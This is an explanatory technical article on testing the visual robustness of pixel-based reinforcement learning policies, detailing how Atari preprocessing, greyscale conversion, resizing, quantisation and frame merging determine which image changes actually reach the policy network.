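# Robustness testing of pixel-based reinforcement learning policies under visual changes and preprocessing

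## What a pixel-based policy sees and what a robustness test measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A pixel-based policy is a program trained this way that chooses its actions from images alone, such as the screen of a video game or the view from a simulated camera. To test its robustness to visual changes, a researcher alters the images given to the trained policy, for example by changing colours, adding noise or replacing the picture of an object, and compares its scores with and without the changes.

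A robustness test is easy to run, but its result is easy to misread because the policy rarely receives the image a person would see. Software first shrinks the image, removes its colour and combines successive frames into one input. This processing can remove a change that is obvious on screen, in which case an unchanged score is not evidence of robustness.

At each step, the program receives an observation, here an image, and picks an action. The environment, meaning the game or simulator, returns a reward and the next observation. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. An episode runs from a reset to a natural end, which in many games is the loss of the last life. The return is the total reward from one episode. The most common testbed is the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator. Its documentation, the Farama Foundation's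 *Environments*, lists 18 possible actions, which are combinations of a joystick direction and a button. The reward is the change in the player's score, so in Atari the return equals the game score.

### One Atari frame on its way to the network

The emulator draws 60 frames a second. Each frame has 210 × 160 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a frame contains 100,800 numbers. The standard preprocessing comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from pixels. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) describes the steps.

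The policy chooses an action every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats it in between. From each group of four frames, the software merges the last two by taking the larger value at every pixel. Merging keeps objects from disappearing, because the console could display only a few moving objects at once and some games drew certain objects on even frames and others on odd ones. The software then reduces colour to luminance, a measure of brightness computed as a weighted sum of the three channels. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual weights: 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. This leaves 33,600 values per frame. Rescaling to 84 × 84 pixels leaves 7,056, or 7% of the values in the original colour frame. Each remaining pixel covers 2.5 raw rows and about 1.9 raw columns, so the picture is slightly squashed vertically.

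The network input is a stack of the four most recent processed images, 28,224 numbers in all. A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this hidden velocity as the reason for stacking, but notes that four images provide only a short memory. The stack spans 16 emulator frames, a little over a quarter of a second, but includes no pixels from eight of them.

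Current libraries follow the recipe but differ in details that can affect a test. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* merges the two frames in colour and converts the result to grey, as the 2015 paper did. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* takes grey images from the emulator and merges those. The order usually makes no difference, but if a pixel is pure red at 200 in one frame and pure blue at 200 in the next, then with the usual weights merging first gives a grey value of 83 and converting first gives 60. Both libraries resize by averaging over areas, whereas *DQN 3.0*, the code that DeepMind released with the 2015 paper, interpolates between neighbouring pixels. Anyone who wants to know what a visual change does to a given policy needs the code that prepared that policy's images in training, because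 a description such as "84 × 84 greyscale" leaves out these details.

### The network

The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of pixels by which a filter moves between positions. The standard Atari network has three such layers:

- 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels with stride 4, which turn the 84 × 84 input into a 20 × 20 grid;
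- 64 filters of 4 × 4 with stride 2, which reduce the grid to 9 × 9;
- 64 filters of 3 × 3 with stride 1, which reduce it to 7 × 7.

After each layer, the network sets negative values to zero. It then flattens the last grid into 3,136 numbers, passes them through a layer of 512 units and produces one output per action. In DQN, each output estimates the future reward from that action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Other training methods use nearly the same layers to produce a probability for each action.

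Each first-layer filter covers a patch of about 20 × 15 raw pixels, so even the earliest weighted sums pool over an area larger than many Atari objects. The 512-unit layer accepts exactly 3,136 numbers, so the network as built cannot take higher-resolution frames. Frames altered for a test must therefore go through the same resizing as any others.

The main alternative is the Impala network, named after a 2018 distributed training system. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution, a pooling step that halves the width and height, and two residual units, which add their input to their output. This makes it much deeper, with 15 convolutional layers instead of three. On some tasks, the choice of network determines whether a policy learns at all, so comparing the two networks' robustness there partly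 measures how well each one plays before any visual change.

### Where 84 × 84 came from

The 84 × 84 input size goes back to the first DQN paper. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) shrank the grey frame to 110 × 84 and then cropped an 84 × 84 region that roughly covered the playing area, only because its GPU convolution code required square inputs. The 2015 version rescales the whole frame to a square without cropping, and the scaling step in *DQN 3.0* does the same. Trumpp and colleagues attribute the crop to both papers, but the difference matters for robustness testing. In the 2013 pipeline, 26 of the 110 rows never reached the network, so a change confined to those rows could not have affected the policy, whereas every part of the screen contributes to the input in the 2015 pipeline.

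The papers justify the shrinking by the computation it saves, and the 2015 paper also cites memory. DQN learned from a store of its last million frames. At one byte per number, these take about 7 gigabytes after processing, compared with about 100 gigabytes as raw colour frames.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) set stricter standards for evaluating Atari policies, covering randomness, when episodes end and how scores are reported. For their DQN runs, they raised the frame skip from four to five but kept the frame merging, the luminance and the four-image history. They did not discuss the 84 × 84 image size, which later work adopted. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* still uses it in 2026, with an extra step for the game Venture so that the dot representing the player does not blur away. Trumpp and colleagues call the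 convention a relic of 2013 hardware and argue for higher resolution.

### When there is no sharper frame

Atari is unusual in having a large raw image and a small processed one. Two other popular benchmarks, Procgen and DeepMind Control, skip most of the shrinking. Procgen is a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) gave all the games a 64 × 64 colour image and left out frame stacking, which they found made little difference. They use the Impala network by default and report that the standard Atari network almost completely fails to train on these games. DeepMind Control is a set of tasks in which a policy makes a simulated body balance, swing or walk. Researchers who train on it from pixels have settled on 84 × 84 colour images in stacks of three.

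| Benchmark | Image from the game or simulator | Network input | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (DQN, 2015) | 210 × 160, colour | 84 × 84, grey, four images | 28,224 |
| Procgen | 64 × 64, colour | the same image, unstacked | 12,288 |
| DeepMind Control from pixels | usually 84 × 84, colour | the same image, three in a stack | 63,504 |

In both of these, the software ordinarily draws the scene at the size the network uses, so there is no detailed frame to compare with a resized one, as there is in Atari. A tester can still get a sharper image by rendering the scene again at a larger size, but the original policy never received that image as input. Trumpp and colleagues built a version of Procgen that can do this, with the same levels and field of view at sizes from 48 × 48 upwards.

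Atari-style games can also run without producing a raw frame. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a large part of the Atari collection to run on graphics processors. To save time, its renderer can scale the game's sprites (the small pictures that make up its objects) once at the start and compose the scene directly at the target size. The network input then has the usual dimensions, but the renderer never produces a 210 × 160 frame.

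### Where a change enters

A visual change can be made to the scene, the raw frame or the network input, and a description such as "a small red square" means something different in each case.

A scene change alters the game before the frame is rendered. Delfosse and colleagues let researchers recolour objects or swap their sprites in the game's code. The altered object still moves, overlaps other objects and flickers as the original did, and its image goes through every later processing step. The risk is that the edit changes more than appearance, for instance when a new sprite also changes what counts as a collision.

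A tester can edit the raw frame without changing the game, by adding noise, a colour filter or a patch. Preprocessing still merges the edited frames, converts them to greyscale, resizes them and rounds the pixel values.

A change at the network input bypasses the preprocessing steps, so everything the tester adds reaches the network, including patterns that no screen could have produced. Each processed image also appears in four successive stacks, so a tester who computes a new change for every stack can alter the same image in four different ways, which is impossible with a change on the screen.

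For the first two places, the relevant quantity is the processed difference, P(x′) − P(x), where x is the recent raw frames, x′ is the same frames after the change and P is the preprocessing. If this difference is zero throughout an episode, the policy receives the same inputs it would have received without the change, and the score can change only by chance.

An unchanged score can also mean that the policy was not using the image much. Atari games are deterministic, and Machado and colleagues point out that a program can reach high scores by memorising a good sequence of actions. They recommend "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. Delfosse and colleagues leave sticky actions off and vary the start of each episode with up to 30 idle moves, which makes it harder to rule out that a policy relies partly on a memorised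 routine.

### Visual changes and new levels

Researchers often use "generalisation" for two different things, one of which is performance beyond the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in their Procgen experiments by training policies on a limited set of levels and testing them on levels from the full range. Policies overfitted heavily to small training sets, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Policies trained on levels in a fixed order got through the first several and looked competent, but almost nothing they had learned carried over to a random order.

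A new level requires new behaviour because the platforms are in different places and the enemies arrive at different times. A purely visual change alters only the picture, so the same moves still work. In a deterministic game, a tester can check for rule changes by recording the actions from an ordinary episode and replaying them from the same start in the altered game. If the score differs, the alteration has changed the rules. Tests of new levels and tests of visual changes overlap in Procgen, where the generator also varies the artwork, so a poor result on new levels may come from unfamiliar layouts, unfamiliar artwork or both.

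### Turning scores into a measure

A loss of seven points is trivial in one Atari game and ruinous in another, so published results divide the loss by something. Normalised impact divides it by the distance between the clean score and a fixed minimum for the game:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\min}}$$

An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the minimum. Accounting for the minimum matters in games with negative scores. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a fall from 21 to 0 has an impact of 0.5, although the raw score drops by 100%.

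Performance change, in the form that Delfosse and colleagues use, compares the policy with a player that acts at random, separately on each version of the game:

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{A_{\text{changed}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{|A_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here A is the policy's advantage over random play, meaning its score minus the random player's score on the same version of the game, whether changed or clean. Negative values are losses.

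In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. Suppose a policy's average score falls from 31.4 to 24.6 after a change to the game itself, and that the random score and the minimum are both 0. The impact is (31.4 − 24.6) / 31.4 = 0.217, and the performance change is (24.6 − 31.4) / 31.4, or −21.7%. A random player ignores the image, so a purely visual change doesn't change its score. If that score is also the minimum, the two formulas differ only in sign.

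Impact and performance change give different results when a modification alters the game's difficulty. Suppose a policy scores 20 in both versions of a game, while the random player scores −20 in the original and 0 in an easier version. The impact is zero, but the performance change is −50% because the policy's advantage over random play falls from 40 points to 20. Impact is the right measure for a question about points, and performance change is the right measure for a question about skill, so a paper that reports only one leaves the other question unanswered.

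Both measures become erratic when the denominator is small. A policy that scores 12 where random play scores 10 has a performance change of −100% after losing two points, which may be within the normal variation between episodes. Reward clipping during training adds another distortion. Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to 1, 0 or −1 while DQN was learning, then tested it on the real scores, and Delfosse and colleagues clip rewards in the same way. A visual change that hides a few very valuable targets can therefore greatly reduce the score while barely changing the clipped reward the policy learned from.

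Gains and losses cancel when signed performance changes are averaged over games, so Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute size of the change. Chance alone inflates this figure because it cannot be negative. Even two batches of episodes from the same unmodified game would give a positive value. The reported figure has to be compared with that value before it can be interpreted as an effect of modifying the game.

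## Working out which colour changes reach the network

Greyscale conversion is the easiest preprocessing step to check by hand, and it removes more than any other colour-related step. With the usual weights, the luminance Y of a pixel is:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

With 8-bit channels there are about 16.8 million colours and only 256 grey levels, so an average of 65,536 colours share each level. A change of ΔR, ΔG and ΔB leaves Y exactly as it was whenever

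$$0.299\,\Delta R + 0.587\,\Delta G + 0.114\,\Delta B = 0$$

If a tester recolours an object from red (200, 0, 0) to green (0, 102, 0), its luminance changes only from 59.8 to 59.874. Both values round to grey level 60, so the preprocessed images are identical. Even an untrained network would keep its score and appear robust to this recolouring.

A brighter green, (0, 200, 0), has a luminance of 117.4, so the object's grey level rises from 60 to 117 and the change reaches the network. Blue has the least influence on the grey level. Raising a pixel's blue value from 0 to 255 adds only 29 levels.

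A recolouring can also hide an object. A white ball, (236, 236, 236), has grey level 236, while a blue background, (45, 50, 184), has grey level 64. If the tester paints the ball olive, (72, 72, 0), its grey level also becomes 64. A person can still see the ball against the blue, but it is missing from the network's input. The score will probably collapse, but this is not evidence that the policy is brittle, because no policy could find the ball in that image. It is therefore worth computing the grey levels of the original object, the recoloured object and every background the object crosses before running a colour test.

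Movement complicates the calculation because the software merges two successive frames by keeping the larger value. Some libraries do this before converting to grey, and others do it after. At the edges of a moving object, a pixel may show the object in one frame and the background in the other. With the blue background above, merging in colour gives (200, 50, 184) for the red object and (45, 102, 184) for the green one, which convert to grey levels 110 and 94. Converting first gives 64 in both cases. The red-green change that disappears for a stationary object can therefore leave a 16-level outline around a moving one if the library merges before converting. On a black background, the change disappears whichever step comes first.

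### How the Atari emulator makes grey

There is no single correct way to turn colour into grey. A blog post by danieltakeshi on DQN's preprocessing says that several formulas exist and that deep_q_rl, an open-source reimplementation of DQN, used the conversion built into the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The current Gymnasium wrapper also gets its grey images from ALE.

The ALE runs on an Atari emulator called Stella, according to Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*. Stella's source code, in the copy that DragonFly BSD hosts, computes grey as 0.2989R + 0.5870G + 0.1140B and then drops the fraction instead of rounding. The weights match the usual ones to three decimal places but add up to 0.9999, so a pure grey of (74, 74, 74) comes out as 73. The red and the green of the first example both come out as 59 instead of 60, so they still match.

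The lost fraction matters when two colours have similar luminances. Olive, (72, 72, 0), and purple, (104, 25, 154), have luminances of about 63.8 and 63.3. Dropping the fraction gives 63 for both, while rounding gives 64 and 63. Recolouring from one to the other would therefore leave the grey value unchanged with Stella's formula, but change it by one level in a library that does its own conversion and rounds. Mixing formulas is also a mistake. If the unchanged frame's grey values came from the emulator and the changed frame's from a different formula, many pixels would differ by one level without any visual change.

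The ALE adds its own code to Stella's, so a tester should confirm the colour-to-grey conversion in the installed version. The ALE can return the same frame in both colour and grey, and comparing the two images for a few known colours is enough to confirm it.

The console's palette limits which recolourings a real game could show. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the testbed, reports that the Atari 2600 has a palette of 128 colours. Farama Foundation's *FAQ* explains that the emulator, Stella, stores each colour code in a byte but uses only seven of the eight bits, so the codes are always even. Stella's colour table holds the corresponding greys at the odd positions.

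Neither (200, 0, 0) nor (0, 102, 0) is in Stella's table for NTSC, the American television standard, so the red-green example works as an edit to the raw frame, but no cartridge could display it with that palette. The olive and blue of the ball example are both in the table. Applying Stella's formula to all 128 colours gives 92 distinct grey levels, and 63 of the colours share their level with at least one other. The palette has 16 hues at eight brightnesses each, and two of the hues, an olive green and a brown, have the same grey level as each other at every brightness. Swapping one for the other throughout a game would be obvious to a player but would not change any frame that a policy receives through this conversion.

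### Policies that receive colour

Procgen and DeepMind Control policies usually receive all three colour channels, so a change of even one level in any channel reaches the network. The change may still have little or no effect on the policy's actions, because training can produce a network that relies mostly on one channel.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found evidence of this in a maze game. They started from a 2022 experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained policies to reach a yellow line in Procgen's Maze, then tested them in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The policies generally went to the gem, which suggested that they relied more on colour than on shape.

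In the original test, preprocessing made line-shaped objects invisible about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time in the 64 × 64 image that the policy received, although people could see both in the 512 × 512 view. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows. A policy could therefore have chosen the gem simply because it was easier to see.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences. They redrew the objects so that every colour channel was either 0 or 255. They also fixed the maze at 5 × 5 and eliminated dead ends, so a policy could always reach one object without passing over the other. The smaller maze cut training from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 policies and test them on over 10 million episodes.

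In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 policies that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each policy on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. Policies stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the goal, so the researchers counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. They also measured how long the policies took, to distinguish a changed preference from a loss of skill. A trained policy took 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves.

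Most policies still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. When it was blue, some policies could no longer navigate efficiently to either object.

Yellow on a screen is full red plus full green, with no blue. For a policy that finds its goal through the green channel, a green line is as bright as a yellow gem and has the shape it saw in training. A policy that relies on the red channel can detect the gem easily, but the green line is much harder to detect. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which channel the policy happened to use. The background textures were not equally bright in the three channels, which could explain why red and green lines gave different results. The results for red and green lines became much more alike when the researchers trained and tested new policies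 on plain black backgrounds.

They then checked whether a policy's preference for a green line over a red one predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which is good support for the channel explanation but leaves a lot unexplained. One policy preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks more like a preference for shape. The evidence is also behavioural, since the researchers inferred which channel a policy used from its choices and did not trace it through the network.

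Variation between training runs matters just as much for robustness testing. Policies with the same architecture, training procedure and skill on the original task made opposite choices when the colours changed. Of a further 512 policies trained to reach a white line, exactly one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. A colour test on a single trained policy can therefore give a result that disappears after retraining with another seed.

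### Rounding to whole grey levels

Small changes may also fail to reach the network because 8-bit images hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255 and describe changes on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easy to specify a change smaller than one grey level. The table shows the result of adding such a change to a whole-number pixel value and then rounding to the nearest level.

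| Change on the 0 to 1 scale | Size in grey levels | Change left after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | none |
| 1/255, about 0.0039 | 1 | 1 level |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 3 levels |

If the software drops the fraction instead, the direction of the change matters. Adding 0.255 to a pixel at level 100 leaves it at 100, but subtracting 0.255 takes it down to 99, so a darkening that should be negligible lowers the whole image by a full level.

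Some pixels have fractional values before rounding, for instance when the change comes before greyscale conversion or during a floating-point calculation. If the fractions are evenly spread, a shift of 0.255 levels changes about a quarter of the pixels by one level. Similarly, adding one level of blue to the raw frame raises the luminance by only 0.114 levels, so the rounded grey value changes for roughly one colour in nine. Guaranteeing a change of at least one grey level takes 9 levels of blue, 4 of red or 2 of green.

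Rounding does not affect changes made after it. The Farama Foundation's wrapper produces an 8-bit image and can divide it by 255 as the last step. If a tester adds 0.001 to the scaled image, the network receives values between grey levels. If the tester saves the altered image in 8-bit form before passing it to the network, the change is usually lost. Two experiments can therefore both report "noise of size 0.001" even though the noise reached the network in only one of them.

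Most of these changes are too small for the game to produce. In Stella's colour table, neighbouring brightnesses of the same hue differ by at least 15 grey levels, or about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is six times the largest change in the table above. A shift of 0.01 across the screen can represent interference somewhere between the emulator and the network, but not a different-looking Atari game.

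A game can change a colour's hue while shifting its grey level by only one. Reddish brown, (124, 44, 0), and olive, (72, 72, 0), are both in the palette and have neighbouring grey levels. Replacing one with the other looks like a complete recolouring to a player but gives the network the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold. The palette limit applies only to single, unblended frames. Merging two frames in colour can create colours outside the palette. *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) describes an option for blending successive frames, off by default, that can do the same.

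### Coarser colour depth

Some pipelines reduce the number of values further. With 3 bits per pixel, there are eight levels, 32 apart. Values from 0 to 31 become 0, values from 32 to 63 become 32, and so on up to 224. If a pixel brightens from 40 to 60, its reduced value stays at 32, but if it brightens from 63 to 64, its reduced value jumps from 32 to 64.

Only seven of the 255 possible one-level steps cross a boundary, so most small changes are removed, but those that cross become 32 times larger. The average difference across all 255 steps is still about 0.9 levels. Reducing the colour depth therefore concentrates small changes in a few pixels and hardly reduces their average size. This helps against random noise if few pixels lie near a boundary, but someone who knows the boundaries can target the pixels that do.

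Atari games have large areas of a single colour, so a small colour change can alter much of the network's input or none of it. The blue background from the ball example has grey level 63 under Stella's formula, so brightening it by one level would move the entire background from 32 to 64. A background at level 48 could brighten by 15 levels without any effect. The same setting can therefore protect a policy in one game but not in another, and a tester has to check where a game's main colours fall relative to the boundaries.

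### Quantisation as a defence

Quantisation, which replaces many possible values with a few, has also been used to defend against adversarial changes, small alterations computed to make a policy act badly. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave each pixel position its own short list of permitted values and replaced each incoming value with the nearest one on the list. Their method learns the lists during training, and the policy trains on the quantised images from the start.

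Learned values may resist small colour changes better than evenly spaced ones. Suppose a pixel is nearly always at level 60 or 120. If those are also the nearest permitted values, the boundary between them is at 90, and a change of less than 30 levels has no effect on either. Even spacing could put a boundary at 61, and raising a pixel from 60 to 62 would then change the network's input.

The Atari experiments used Freeway and Pong, with four permitted values per pixel and a variant of DQN. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most disturbs the policy while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. For comparison, the researchers tested evenly spaced values and RADIAL, a method of adversarial training, which penalises a policy during training for changing its behaviour under small worst-case changes. These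 are the Freeway scores:

| Policy | No attack | Up to 3 levels per pixel | Up to 5 levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN, evenly spaced values | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| DQN, learned values | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| RADIAL, evenly spaced values | 33.9 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| RADIAL, learned values | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 |

Under attack, quantisation to 3 levels took DQN from total failure to nearly its normal score, and it barely lowered the score when there was no attack. Luu and colleagues conclude that learned values work better than evenly spaced ones, but the DQN results hardly support this, because the scores under attack differ by only 0.2 and 0.3 points and the standard errors range from 0.6 to 1.7. In Freeway, nearly all of the benefit came from having few values, regardless of how the researchers chose them. The learned values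 did better in five simulated-robot tasks whose inputs were short lists of measurements instead of images.

The protection also held only for small changes. In Pong, with changes of up to 10 levels, the policy with learned values scored −20.3 and the policy with evenly spaced values scored −21, the lowest possible score.

It is also unclear whether the attack was adapted to quantisation. Projected gradient descent relies on calculating how the policy's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. With quantisation, a slight change usually has no effect, so the calculated response is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by ignoring the quantisation step when calculating the direction and applying it again when testing the result. Luu and colleagues describe the same shortcut for their own quantisation step, but they do not state whether their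 attack used it. They also list the difficulty of calculating a direction through quantisation as an advantage of such defences.

This leaves two explanations for the high Freeway scores. Quantisation may have removed the harmful changes, or the attack may have failed to find harmful changes that existed. The lower scores at 5 and 10 levels show that some changes reached the network, but they don't measure how thorough the attack's search was. A stronger test would find pixels close to a quantisation boundary, push them across it and keep the most harmful changes.

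The same experiments offer some support for measuring the difference between inputs after preprocessing. Luu and colleagues compared clean and attacked inputs after quantisation and found a high rank correlation between the size of this difference and the relative loss of performance.

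## Working out which small or brief details reach the network

A change that survives the conversion to grey can still disappear in two later steps. Resizing averages or discards neighbouring pixels, and frame skipping and merging discard or combine neighbouring frames. A tester can use simple arithmetic to work out in advance whether a one-pixel dot or a one-frame flash will reach the network.

### Three ways to shrink a frame

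Resizing software finds where each output pixel falls on the raw frame and computes its value from the raw pixels there. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the single closest pixel. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four closest, giving nearer pixels more weight. Area resizing averages all the raw pixels that the output pixel covers, weighting partly covered ones by the fraction covered.

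On an Atari frame, 210 rows become 84, a factor of 2.5, and 160 columns become 84, a factor of 1.905. With area resizing, a raw row that lies entirely inside one output row supplies 1/2.5 = 0.4 of its value, and a raw column supplies 1/1.905 = 0.525. The largest share that one raw pixel can have in an output pixel is therefore

$$0.4 \times 0.525 = 0.21$$

If a single raw pixel brightens by 100 levels, one pixel of the network input brightens by at most 21. A raw pixel that straddles a boundary between output pixels has a smaller effect on each of them. Raw rows 2, 7, 12 and every fifth row after that (counting from zero) are split evenly between two output rows. If the pixel's column is also split nearly in half, no output pixel receives more than 5.5% of the change. On a flat background, a change to one raw pixel alters the rounded output only if it is at least 3 grey levels in the best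 position, or 10 in the worst.

Plain bilinear resizing leaves some rows out altogether. The source code of JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, places the centre of each pixel half a pixel from its edge. With that convention, output row r takes its value from raw position

$$y = 2.5(r + 0.5) - 0.5 = 2.5r + 0.75$$

The first four output rows fall at positions 0.75, 3.25, 5.75 and 8.25 in the raw frame, so they use raw rows 0–1, 3–4, 5–6 and 8–9. The resize skips 42 rows (2, 7, 12 and so on), and a tester could paint them all white without changing the network input. It uses every column, but eight of the 160 never get a weight above about 0.07.

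Suppose a horizontal line, one raw row high and 200 levels brighter than a black background, moves down the screen one row at a time. The two methods give these brightnesses:

| Raw row of the line | Area resizing | Plain bilinear resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 150 |
| 2 | 40 in each of two output rows | nothing |
| 3 | 80 | 150 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 |

A person would see a line of constant brightness moving steadily, but after plain bilinear resizing, the line flickers and periodically vanishes in the network's input.

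Which rows are lost in bilinear resizing depends on the library and its settings, because many libraries can smooth the image as they shrink it. They widen the filter so that each output pixel averages a larger neighbourhood and no raw pixel is skipped. JAX smooths by default. Keras, a neural-network library, does not, according to Posit's *op image resize*, the documentation of the R version. Among common image libraries, Pillow smooths when it shrinks an image with its bilinear method, but OpenCV does not. With smoothing, one raw Atari pixel has a share of at most about 0.18 away from the edges of the frame, close to the figure for area resizing. Without it, the share ranges from 0 to 0.73.

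Tests that shift the picture also depend on the resizing factors. A one-pixel shift of the network input equals a shift of 2.5 rows or 1.9 columns in the raw frame. The console cannot move its picture by half a row, so a vertical shift of one input pixel has no exact equivalent on the screen. The smallest exact match is a shift of five raw rows, which equals two input rows. A paper that reports a "one-pixel shift" therefore needs to state whether it shifted the raw frame or the resized input.

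### Fine patterns that turn into coarse ones

Shrinking can also create patterns that were not on the screen, an effect called aliasing. According to the documentation for SplineOps, an image-processing library, fine detail turns into coarser ripples without enough smoothing.

A striped texture shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tester fills an area with horizontal stripes one raw row high, alternating between grey levels 0 and 200. Away from the edges, the output rows repeat in groups of four:

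| Resizing method | Grey levels of four successive output rows | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 200, 200 | 200 |
| Plain bilinear | 150, 150, 50, 50 | 100 |
| Area | 80, 80, 120, 120 | 40 |
| Bilinear with smoothing | 104, 104, 96, 96 | 8 |

All four methods produce bands two output rows (five raw rows) high that differ only in strength. An ideal method would give a uniform 100, because the stripes are too fine for an 84-row image to show. A policy that loses points on this texture may be reacting to bands that no one can see on the screen. Area resizing weakens the bands but doesn't remove them, even though JAX's documentation describes area averaging as an anti-aliasing filter.

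### The dot in Venture

In parts of the Atari game Venture, the player appears as a small bright dot. To preserve this dot, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a max-pooling step just before resizing, which keeps only the brightest pixel in each 2 × 2 block of the grey frame. This reduces the frame to 105 × 80, and bilinear resizing then brings it to 84 × 84. The paper resizes frames from Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! without this step.

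Pooling keeps a one-pixel bright dot on a black background at full brightness and spreads it over a whole block. The bilinear resize that follows shrinks the image by a factor of only 1.25 vertically and enlarges it slightly horizontally. If this resize does not smooth, some output pixel always receives at least 0.2 of the dot's brightness. If the raw frame were resized the same way without pooling, a dot in row 2 would disappear.

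Small dark details are more easily lost, because a single dark pixel vanishes if any other pixel in its block is bright. A dark patch must be at least 3 × 3 pixels to be certain of filling a whole block wherever it lies. A policy trained on these images should therefore be more sensitive to small bright spots and less sensitive to small dark ones than a policy trained on directly resized frames. The extra step's effect on the score is unknown, because the work's comparisons of design choices covered only Montezuma's Revenge.

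### Pictures that change when they shrink

Security researchers have studied an extreme version of these effects, the image-scaling attack. An attacker works out which pixels the resizing software will read and changes mainly those, so that a picture of one thing shrinks into a picture of another. This is easier when the reduction is large. Nearest-neighbour resizing that shrinks a photograph tenfold in each direction reads only one pixel in a hundred, and people may not notice changes to so few. When it shrinks an Atari frame, it reads 7,056 of 33,600 pixels, or 21%, so replacing the whole picture would be hard to hide. The other 79% could change freely without affecting the policy.

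The pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps can depend on the software. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) built a 6 × 6 test image that became entirely black when resized to 3 × 3 with this method in Pillow, and entirely white in OpenCV. They attribute this to different rounding. On an Atari frame, rounding down from the top edge of each output row selects raw rows starting with 0, 2, 5 and 7, whereas taking the row at its centre selects rows starting with 1, 3, 6 and 8. The two methods have no selected rows in common anywhere on the screen.

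Area resizing uses every pixel, which makes it much harder to hide a picture in the image, but it can still average away a visible one. For example, a mid-grey background could have a pattern that repeats every five rows, with the first and fourth rows brightened by 30 levels, the second and fifth darkened by 30, and the third unchanged. Each brightened row shares an output row with an equally darkened one, so the averages stay the same and the network receives identical input, even though stripes cover the screen. Plain bilinear resizing would turn the same pattern into alternating changes of −15 and +15 levels.

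The reverse happens if the tester brightens only rows 2, 7, 12 and so on by 100 levels. Plain bilinear resizing drops the change, and area resizing brightens the whole image by 20 levels. Calling either texture weak or strong makes little sense without naming the resizing method.

### Changes that last a few frames

Because the usual Atari pipeline merges only the last two frames of each group of four, a change to the raw image that lasts only for the first two never reaches the network. (A change to the game itself may still alter what happens next.)

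Merging treats bright and dark changes differently. A bright flash in either of the last two frames survives at full strength. A dark flash survives only if it covers both, because otherwise the unaltered frame supplies the larger value. The table assumes a still scene and counts at how many of the four possible starting frames a flash reaches the network:

| Length of flash | Bright flash | Dark flash |
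|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 frames | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 frames | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 frames | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 frames | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

At 60 frames a second, a bright flash lasting 50 milliseconds always reaches the network, but a dark flash must last 83 milliseconds to be certain of reaching it. Blacking out single raw frames at random would make any policy appear perfectly robust in still scenes.

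Merging two frames does not preserve every flickering object. PettingZoo's *Atari*, the documentation of a library for multiplayer games, notes that Wizard of Wor sometimes draws objects only every third frame. Such an object is missing from both merged frames, and therefore from the processed image, a third of the time, even when the tester changes nothing. Someone who compares only altered inputs could mistake these gaps for an effect of the alteration.

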